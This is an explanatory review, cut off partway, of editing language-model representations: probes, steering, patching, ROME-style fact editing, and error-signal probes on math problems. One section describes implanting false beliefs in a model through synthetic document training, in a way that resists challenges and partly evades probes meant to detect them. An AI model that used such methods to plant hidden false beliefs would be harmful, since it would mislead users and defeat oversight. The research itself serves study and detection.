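# Stored facts and process states as targets for editing a language model's representations

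## What does it mean to edit a representation, and what are the two kinds of target?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have learned to find human-readable properties in them, such as the language of a sentence, the city where a landmark stands, or the likelihood that an answer is wrong. Editing a representation means changing the numbers that carry such a property to change what the model does. This practice is often called representation engineering. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers on it in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They describe a common sequence in which researchers identify how a model represents a concept, then use that knowledge to control the model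 by modifying either its activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) or its weights (the fixed parameters that training produced).

Some of these edits target facts the model has learned about the world, such as which city a landmark is in. Others target the state of the model's current computation, such as whether it contains an error, how confident the model is in its answer, or how hard the problem is. It is disputed whether the two respond to editing in the same way. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that researchers can edit facts but can only read error signals.

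### One factual question inside a model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" to follow a fact through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The expected next word is "Seattle". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through 48 layers, each containing two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the information accumulated at each token separately.

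Neither component replaces a token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

h(layer) = h(layer − 1) + attention output + MLP output

The vector h at one token and one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The residual stream is the running sum from the first layer to the last. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel that carries information between components across layers and positions. Changing a hidden state therefore changes the input of every later component that reads from it, which is why researchers make most edits there. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2), and "Seattle" should have the highest probability.

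The prompt does not contain the word, so the model has to get it from its weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how this happens in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Over the early layers, MLP blocks add attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token, here the end of "Needle". The relation ("is in downtown") passes to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state.

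Geva and colleagues saw information about a subject accumulate in its hidden state. When they translated GPT-2's hidden state at the end of "Iron Man" into vocabulary words, the top entries included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". To find out when information moves to the last token, they blocked that token's attention to earlier words. Blocking its attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, while blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

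Recalling a fact about a name of several tokens takes an extra step. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealized example in which an attention head carries "Michael" forward to the "Jordan" token, and an MLP there retrieves "plays basketball". But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models from the Qwen family, early attention layers contribute more than MLP blocks to recall at the subject's last token. The claim that facts sit in the MLPs is therefore true of only some models.

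### Four tools

A probe reads a property and changes nothing. To build one, a researcher collects hidden states from many runs, labels each run (1 if the answer was wrong, say, and 0 if it was right) and fits a simple classifier, usually a linear one:

score = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state h, w·h is the sum of each weight times its corresponding number, and b is a constant. The vector w gives a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises as h moves along it. A simpler way to get a direction is to average the hidden states of the cases with the property and subtract the average of those without it. This mean-difference direction may differ from w even when both separate the cases well.

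Researchers commonly grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good AUROC shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model's visible output may reveal it too. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) therefore first builds the best available detector from prompts, outputs and repeated answers, then measures how much the hidden states add.

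Steering changes the hidden state while the model runs, by adding a direction v with strength a:

h' = h + a·v

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), v comes from a pair of prompts with opposite properties, such as love and hate. The method runs both through the model and takes the difference between their hidden states at one layer. A negative a pushes the other way. Steering can also take a direction out. If v has length one, then h·v measures how much of v the hidden state contains, and

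h' = h − a·(h·v)·v

deletes that component when a = 1 and reverses its sign when a = 2.

Ablation means removing something to see what depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which overwrites activations with zeros, from mean ablation, which overwrites them with their average over a dataset. They prefer mean ablation as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a model.

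Activation patching takes its replacement from a real run of the same model:

h' = (1 − a)·h_target + a·h_source

When a = 1, which is the usual choice, the source state fully replaces the target state; smaller values blend the two. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of running "The Louvre is in", saving the activations, then running "The Colosseum is in" with some of its activations overwritten by the saved ones. If the probability of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the patched location carries information about the landmark. The choice of source determines what the experiment can detect, so patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead show where the model represents the language of the prompt.

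Patching a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the original state was necessary. But if an output depends on two components at once, restoring either one alone does nothing because the other remains corrupted, so a researcher who tried only this would wrongly dismiss both.

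Weight editing changes the model itself, and the change persists in every later run. Suppose that inside an MLP block a pattern k stands for the Space Needle, and that a weight matrix W turns k into an output that leads to "Seattle". An editor looks for a small change to the matrix:

W' = W + ΔW, chosen so that W'·k = m

where m is an output that leads to "Paris". In the method of Meng and colleagues, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, ΔW is the product of a single column and a single row of numbers, chosen to disturb the block's other associations as little as possible.

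Weight edits can target more than facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, adjusted every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no component could write along a chosen direction, which is a permanent version of steering that direction out. The choice of tool is therefore separate from the choice of target, although in practice researchers have mostly used weight editing for facts and steering for everything else.

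### Stored facts and process states

A stored fact is an association formed in the weights during training, such as the one between the Space Needle and Seattle. Meng and colleagues write each association as a subject, a relation and an object. The association remains in the weights when the model isn't running, and it appears in the hidden states when the model processes a relevant prompt. An editor can therefore change either the weights or the hidden states of a single run.

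Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, edited the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku during a run. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates internal features (components that stand for recognizable concepts) for Texas and answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The edit did not change the weights, so without it the model would have answered "Austin" again on the next run.

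A process state is an internal signal of how the current computation is going, such as "this calculation has gone wrong". The model computes this signal anew on every run, so the weights contain at most the mechanism that produces it. To change the signal for one problem, an editor has to edit the hidden states, because editing the weights would change the mechanism for all problems.

Process states come in three groups, according to what they track.

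**Error or correctness.** Yuan and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a problem about a farmer with 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and asked for the weekly total. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, the model correctly found 260 litres a day. It then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and answered 7,800 instead of 1,820. A probe on the hidden states estimated the likelihood of error at 0.932. On a ticket-price problem that the same model solved correctly, the estimate was 0.004.

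**Confidence** is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and it can be badly off. The model rated its confidence in the 7,800 litres at 5 out of 5. Error needs a separate name because it is determined by an outside answer key. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, rate its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They found information about the coming rating in the hidden state at the line break right after the answer, where the model does not yet have access to the request for a rating.

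**Effort or difficulty.** Effort is the amount of computation a model spends on a problem, and researchers usually measure it by the length of the chain of thought. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a linear predictor that estimates from hidden states how many reasoning tokens a model will use. Difficulty is a property of the problem, but models also represent it internally. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), a study of 60 models, reports that human ratings of difficulty lay along a linear direction in the hidden states. Harder problems are likely to get longer reasoning, but a model could represent difficulty without adjusting its effort.

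Many familiar targets of steering are neither stored facts nor process states. Love, hate, politeness and a tendency to refuse harmful requests are not facts about a subject, and they do not track how a computation is going. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) draws an earlier, similar distinction between "concepts", which are static properties such as truthfulness, and "functions", which are dynamic ones such as writing correct Python code. The two distinctions divide targets differently, since truthfulness is static in that scheme but is not a stored fact like the location of a tower.

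Some representations have features of both kinds of target. Ferrando and colleagues searched Gemma 2, another family of open-weight models from Google, for directions that respond to whether the model can recall anything about a name. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some directions became active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James, and others almost only on unknown ones, such as an invented player called Wilson Brown. The same directions distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, songs and cities. They resemble process states because they represent whether the model knows about an entity, rather than facts such as a player's birthday or team, and this bears on whether an answer is likely to be good. They also resemble stored facts because they depend on what the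 model learned about a name in training, not on how one particular calculation turned out.

The signal can also fail to match the knowledge it tracks. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Features for a known name were weakly active, even though the model lacked the fact it needed to answer. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer, which is called abstention.

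When Ferrando and colleagues edited this borderline signal by steering the smaller Gemma 2 chat model along the "unknown" direction, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than without steering. It also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Steering along the "known" direction led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. The edits changed whether the model answered but could not supply a fact it had never learned.

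### The claim under test

Yuan and colleagues describe the error signal as a "diagnostic readout, not a causal lever". A diagnostic signal predicts an outcome, but editing it does not change that outcome as intended, which editing a causal lever reliably does. They compare the signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever but cannot cure it. Their evidence is that steering, patching and two other attempts to use the signal did not meaningfully improve accuracy on mathematics problems. They argue that these attempts failed because the quality of reasoning emerges from computation spread over many layers, whereas a fact has a localized representation that methods such as ROME can edit. They conclude that error representations during reasoning are "fundamentally different" from representations of factual knowledge.

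Taken literally, this claim is about errors in reasoning. Ferrando and colleagues' result already counts against the broader claim that process states in general are readable but not editable, if "I know this person" is a process state. Still, there are signs that errors are not the only states that are easier to read than to edit. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that a probe can read a difficulty direction, but that steering along it had no more effect than steering along a random direction of the same size. Whether a state can be read and whether it can be edited therefore need to be tested separately for each kind of state.

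That evidence must first show whether an edit changes the output at all. The change should go in the predicted direction, grow with the strength of the edit, and be larger than the change produced by an edit of equal size in a random direction. A process state that passes this test influences the output and doesn't just reflect something computed elsewhere. The claim would gain support if edits to the error direction failed this test across many models and methods while fact edits kept passing.

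Making the output correct is a harder test, and it applies differently to the two kinds of target. Someone who edits a fact supplies the new answer, which need not be true. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements and counted an edit as effective when the model came to prefer the false answer to the true one, such as Paris as the location of the Space Needle. Subtracting an error direction doesn't supply an answer, so the model has to find the right one itself. An edit to an error signal could therefore change behaviour a great deal, for instance by making the model stop or check its work, without improving accuracy. Such a result would be evidence against calling the signal a "readout", but it wouldn't show that editing the signal can repair reasoning.

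How much we can conclude from either result depends on the edit's side effects. Meng and colleagues checked whether an edited fact survived rephrasing, whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same, and whether the model still wrote fluent text. Steering needs the same checks. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how steering that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on individual prompts, and how high strengths can degrade the text. The claim would be weaker if fact edits damaged neighbouring facts, or if a process state could be edited at strengths that left the rest of the model's behaviour intact. If the text becomes incoherent, the result supports neither side, because the edit may have pushed the model off-manifold, meaning outside the range of hidden states it produces on its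 own.

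## How is a stored fact edited, and how deep does the edit go?

Meng and colleagues developed ROME, Yuan and colleagues' example of a method for editing facts, while trying to find where GPT-2 XL stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They searched for the hidden states that matter most when the model recalls the fact, then rewrote the weights that produce those states. If this changed the fact and little else, they would have good reason to think the model stored the fact in those weights.

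### Finding the hidden states that matter

The search method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It runs the model on one prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses information about which landmark the prompt names, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
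3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The effect of a hidden state is the probability it restores:

effect = P("Seattle", with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle", with noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace in which noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state recovers much of the lost probability, that state must carry information about the landmark that later layers use.

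Meng and colleagues found that, on average over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring only the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The strong effect at the end of the subject's name, in the middle of the network, was a new finding.

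To find which component was responsible, they restored only the output of MLP blocks at the subject's last token. This recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They then restored an early hidden state but froze the MLP blocks at that token in their corrupted condition. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, whereas freezing attention made no similar difference. The early hidden states apparently identify the landmark, and MLP blocks in the middle layers use that to retrieve what the model has memorized about it.

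### An MLP block as a store of keys and values

An MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng and colleagues treat W's input vector as a key and its output vector as a value. The key represents the subject, and the value contains facts about it. W can hold many such pairs if the keys point in sufficiently different directions.

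To insert a new pair (k\*, v\*), ROME minimizes the total squared error on the existing pairs while requiring that W'k\* = v\*. This problem has an exact solution:

W' = W + L·(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

L = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

L is a rescaled version of v\* − Wk\*, the gap between the value the edit should produce and the one the block gives now. C, which the researchers estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, summarizes the keys the block normally receives. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Every column of the update is a multiple of L, so the edit can only move the output along L, whatever key comes in. How far the output moves depends on how much the key overlaps with C⁻¹k\*.

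A small example shows what happens to other facts. Suppose that C is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and that all keys have length one. Then L is simply v\* − Wk\*, and for any other key k:

W'k = Wk + L·(k\*·k)

Here k\*·k is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. Suppose the output has two numbers, one that favours "Seattle" and one that favours "Paris". The block gives (4, 0) for the Space Needle and the editor wants (0, 4), so L = (−4, 4). Suppose another Seattle landmark has the output (3, 1). If its key has a cosine of 0.1 with k\*, the edit adds a tenth of L to its output, giving (2.6, 1.4), which still favours "Seattle". If the cosine were 0.6, the output would become (0.6, 3.4), which favours "Paris", so the edit would change that landmark's location too.

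In a real model, C is not the identity matrix. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the parts of k\* that many ordinary keys share, so the edit depends more on what is distinctive about the subject.

ROME chooses k\* by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averaging the keys. It chooses v\* by searching for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when the MLP block outputs that vector at the end of "Space Needle". The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a landmark.

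With ROME, the editor therefore supplies the answer, such as "located in Paris", and an optimizer finds a vector that makes the model produce it. ROME does not search the model for an existing representation of that answer to copy. Someone editing an error signal cannot supply the answer in this way.

### What ROME changed

To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to which a model initially assigns low probability. On 7,500 of them, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one in GPT-2 XL in 100.0% of cases, after rounding. The new answer was also more probable on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the new statement succeeded just as often on the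 edited prompt but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

The generated text also changed in a fairly consistent way. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, the same wrong answer it gave before the edit. Another editing method made the model repeat the word "medicine" over and over.

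These results show that a small change to one matrix can do more than make a model repeat a sentence. But the inserted association works in only one direction. Changing the answer to "The Space Needle is in" does not change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. Meng and colleagues also warn that an edited model guesses plausible new details without evidence, as it did with Curie's vaccine.

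### From one fact to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) can insert many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), later methods have refined the update rule, or the part of the weights it can change, but still look up a subject to predict what follows it. AlphaEdit, a widely used example, restricts the update to directions that do not affect a set of preserved facts. In the example above, this would mean forcing the overlap with every preserved key to zero.

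Many applications would need to edit the same model repeatedly as the world changes. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that this sequential editing is harder than you would expect from single edits, because small unintended changes add up and later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones.

Recent methods have reduced this damage considerably, though how much depends on the method. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports making 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence and measures the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. With the paper's own method, perplexity rose only from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000. AlphaEdit and two other methods caused larger increases, and AlphaEdit also noticeably lowered scores on programming and science tests.

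When ROME inserts a fact, the rank-one form of its update can reveal which layer it changed, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes.

### Editing a fact while the model runs

An editor can also leave the weights alone and change what the hidden states represent. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2024), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, do this with a method called REMEDI. It takes the hidden state of an entity, such as "John", and the model's own encoding of an attribute, such as "plays the oboe", and combines them:

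z = h(entity) + M·h(attribute) + b

The new state z replaces the old one at a single token and layer. Training finds the matrix M and the vector b that make the model's continuation fit the attribute, so that "John went to work at" leads to "the concert hall". It also lowers the probability of the old answer and penalizes changes to the text in between. The same M and b work for entities and attributes that were not in the training data.

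On 5,000 held-out CounterFact cases, REMEDI, which edits activations, made GPT-J prefer the new answer 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% when the new fact was simply stated in the prompt. ROME reached 100%.

Hidden-state edits can also target facts that no weight edit could, because the facts appear only in the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a sentence from a person's biography and asked for the person's occupation. In one case the text mentioned "Anita's law office", yet the model called Anita a nurse. REMEDI wrote the information from the sentence into the hidden state of the name, which raised accuracy from 55% to 71%. With the biography removed from the prompt, the edit alone raised accuracy from 5% to 66%.

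REMEDI affects only the entity it edits, and only in that run. Hernandez and colleagues contrast this with ROME, which they say changes facts about related entities about 21% of the time. That figure may overstate the damage, because the unedited model also gets many of these facts wrong. Meng and colleagues measured almost the same error rate for ROME on GPT-J. After an edit, the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the new one for 78.9% of similar subjects, compared with 83.0% before the edit.

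Edits to hidden states also have side effects. When REMEDI changed the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. The model had filled in details that usually go with opera, at the expense of other facts about Euler. On a measure of how much of an entity's original description was preserved, REMEDI scored 24.8 and ROME 27.0, compared with 40.5 when the prompt stated the new fact.

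When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations, they changed only an intermediate step, and the model retrieved the new capital itself. This is stronger evidence that a representation has a causal role than an edit optimized to produce one word, because later computation used the new concept correctly. The edit may have worked partly because California was already a well-formed concept in the model, linked to its capital, whereas ROME and REMEDI often have to create a combination that the model has never learned.

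### Does an edit have to hit the place where the fact is stored?

The history of ROME suggests a simple explanation for why facts are editable, which is that researchers can find where a fact is stored and change it there. Yuan and colleagues rely on a version of this explanation when they contrast localized facts with reasoning spread over many layers.

Hase and colleagues tested whether location matters. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one, which gave them a measure of how much information about that fact each layer's MLP block carried. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. Their measure of success was how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

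rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Edits did not work better at layers where tracing found more of the fact, although they should if facts are easiest to edit where they are stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and the tracing result alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

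ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there may have been little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in these experiments, which left much more unexplained, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The pattern also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and another way of locating facts.

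They suggest that because information about a subject builds up over many layers, a strong edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could hold a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a fact equally well.

Tracing correctly identified the token to edit. ROME works best at the last token of the subject, where edits carry over to rephrased prompts and leave similar subjects unchanged. The failed prediction was about layers, which is what matters for Yuan and colleagues' explanation. If ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where tracing finds little sign of it, then the fact doesn't need to be concentrated in a few layers to be editable. Error signals may still be harder to edit than facts, but there would have to be another reason.

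### The old answer can come back

If an edit overrides an association without removing it, the original might return in some contexts. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) show that this happens in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, and call it superficial editing. In one example, they used ROME to change the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name. When they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words, the model went back to Biden.

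The added text was either a question containing the old answer, a short Wikipedia summary about it, or the old answer repeated many times. With the Wikipedia summary, the old answer returned in 55% of cases for ROME, 53% for MEMIT and 73% for AlphaEdit. All three editing methods had scored 100% on the standard test with the same set of facts.

These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary edit fails, because Xie and colleagues built the dataset only from cases in which added text had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or an earlier method called MEND. Some of the added text might also change the answer of an unedited model. A prompt that repeats "Apple" ten times makes "Apple" a likely next word, whatever the model has stored about Tim Cook's employer. The experiment does show that the old fact can still be recoverable after an edit with a perfect score.

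To find where the old answer comes from, Xie and colleagues took hidden states from runs with the added text and patched them into runs without it. Patching the last token of the prompt in the later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. They traced this effect to particular attention heads that bring information about the old answer to that token. In earlier layers, the added text mainly weakened the new answer at the end of the subject's name and did little to strengthen the old one. MLP edits such as ROME's thus seem to leave a second route to the original fact, as expected if several parts of the network can supply it.

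Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness without using text designed to bring the old answer back. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, they made 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each of three recent methods. Standard evaluations often feed the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer while it is answering. By that measure, the methods succeeded on 90% to 96% of edits. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, success fell to between 59% and 78%.

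They then asked the edited models to choose between the old answer and the new one. They also asked the question after showing the models a passage that supported the old answer. The unedited model had written that passage from its own knowledge.

| Model | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Chooses it after a passage for the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
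| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit wrote the new answer far more often than they chose it from a list of options, a pattern Gu and colleagues call surface compliance. When "uncertain" was one of the options, these models chose it much more often than the unedited model did, so the edits had weakened the old answer without establishing the new one.

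AlphaEdit did much better on the plain choice, which is good evidence that a weight edit can change more than a single completion. Its result with the passage is harder to interpret, because a model should often follow a document in its prompt, and the unedited model also moved towards the old answer. But after one passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model's rate of choosing the new answer fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's rate.

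Later edits to the same facts succeeded less often. Gu and colleagues replaced the 1,000 new answers with a different set, then restored the first set with another round of edits. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. The study covers a single dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters, but keeping a model current would require updating the same fact more than once.

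### The new answer can spread too far, or not far enough

Edits can also fail because the new answer is too strong. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Luka Doncic, a basketball player who moved from the Dallas Mavericks to the Los Angeles Lakers. After an edit that updates his team, a model may also give "Lakers" a high probability when someone asks who Doncic plays with, although the right answer is a teammate's name. The paper calls this overfitting, meaning that the model has linked the subject to the new word more tightly than to the relation it should express.

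The way ROME and similar methods choose v\* helps explain this failure. They optimize v\* to raise the probability of one answer to one kind of prompt. That objective doesn't require v\* to mean "plays for the Lakers" in a way that later layers can combine with other questions. ROME also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", which protects the subject's general description but not every other relation.

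REACT edits hidden states to avoid overfitting. For each fact, it compares the model's hidden states on 512 pairs of prompts and computes a direction for the change. A separate classifier detects whether a prompt is related to the edit. If the prompt is unrelated, the hidden states stay as they are.

Zhong and colleagues tested REACT on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The edited model gave the new answer to the prompt used for the edit 95.6% of the time and to rephrased prompts 82.2% of the time, and all the unrelated facts they tested stayed the same. They also tested whether the model could use the new fact in a further step. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the chief executive of Microsoft, for example, the model should name him when asked who runs the developer of the Universal Windows Platform. It answered 49.7% of such questions correctly, which was better than with the other methods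 they compared.

Measuring success only on the edited prompt can make a worse editing method look better. A simpler version of the method replaced the fact-specific directions with one learned vector that was the same for every edit. Its success on the edited prompt was slightly higher than the full method's, at 95.9%, but its success fell to 27.3% on rephrased prompts and 23.3% on further steps. On questions about a different relation, such as Doncic's teammates, the model gave the edited answer an average probability of 86%, compared with 0.2% for the full method.

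The Texas-to-California swap shows that an edit can carry through a second step of reasoning, because it also changed the capital the model gave. But one example in one model does not show how often this happens, and in larger tests it does not happen reliably.

### How deeply can a model take in a new fact?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these tests. It defines "belief depth" as how closely an inserted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. A deep edit should affect related tasks, survive challenges, and produce hidden states that resemble those for true statements.

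They inserted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Some were plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted basic science, such as a claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Each claim came with a description of several paragraphs, covering its background and implications. They compared three ways of inserting it:

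- **Prompting** put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions written by another model.
- **Mechanistic editing** split the description into single-sentence facts and inserted them with AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document training** fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

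Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model applied a claim in related tasks that didn't ask about it directly. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training generally led the model to apply the claim in such tasks, but mechanistic editing did not. It often inserted one part or consequence of a claim without making the rest consistent with it.

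To challenge the inserted claims, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The model gave up claims inserted by prompting or mechanistic editing but mostly kept those from document training. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, allowing up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning barely reduced support for the trained-in claims.

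The test of the hidden states used a probe trained on 200 ordinary questions to tell true statements from false ones. After document training, the probe usually classified the inserted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most obviously false claims. Prompting had a similar effect on the probe, even though the model abandoned claims inserted this way when challenged. Such a probe result alone therefore does not show that a fact is deeply embedded.

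A harder version of the test put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones inserted by document training, including all the events from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five from before. A probe can also succeed without the model representing the fact as false. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which the probe may have detected instead.

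The comparison is somewhat unfair to mechanistic editing. AlphaEdit was built to replace one short answer with another, but here it had to insert a whole story, sentence by sentence. Document training used tens of thousands of examples and could change the weights much more freely. The main lesson is that document training can make a model take in a false fact deeply enough to use and defend it, but this method is closer to teaching than to editing a located representation.

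Even this method had limits when a claim conflicted with too much of the model's other knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it, so whether the fact counts as edited depends on how the model is tested.

Facts are therefore editable in a narrow sense. An editor can almost always get the model to give a new answer they supply, by changing either the weights or the hidden states. It is much less certain that the old answer won't return, that related answers will change to match, or that the model will keep the new answer when someone argues against it. This uneven record is the right standard for judging edits to an error signal.

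## Can the signal that a model is making an error be used to fix the error?

An edit to an error signal, unlike an edit to a fact, helps only if the model then finds the right answer itself. Yuan and colleagues first checked that such a signal exists, then tested whether editing it leads the model to the right answer on mathematics problems.

### Reading the signal

Each model wrote solutions to 100 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The researchers saved the hidden state at the last token of each chain of thought and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the final answer was wrong. They chose the layer by cross-validation, which trains the probe on four fifths of the problems, tests it on the rest, and repeats until every problem has been tested once. For five of the nine models, they also report results on 200 new problems.

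| Model | Problems solved | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |

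The paper's probe reached its headline AUROC of 0.95 on the 3B Qwen model, well above the model's own confidence ratings (0.674) and the agreement among five sampled answers (0.823). The probe did worse on other models, and its score on the 1.5B model fell sharply on new problems. Cross-validation scores tend to be too high when researchers also use them to pick the layer, especially with only 100 examples and thousands of numbers in each hidden state.

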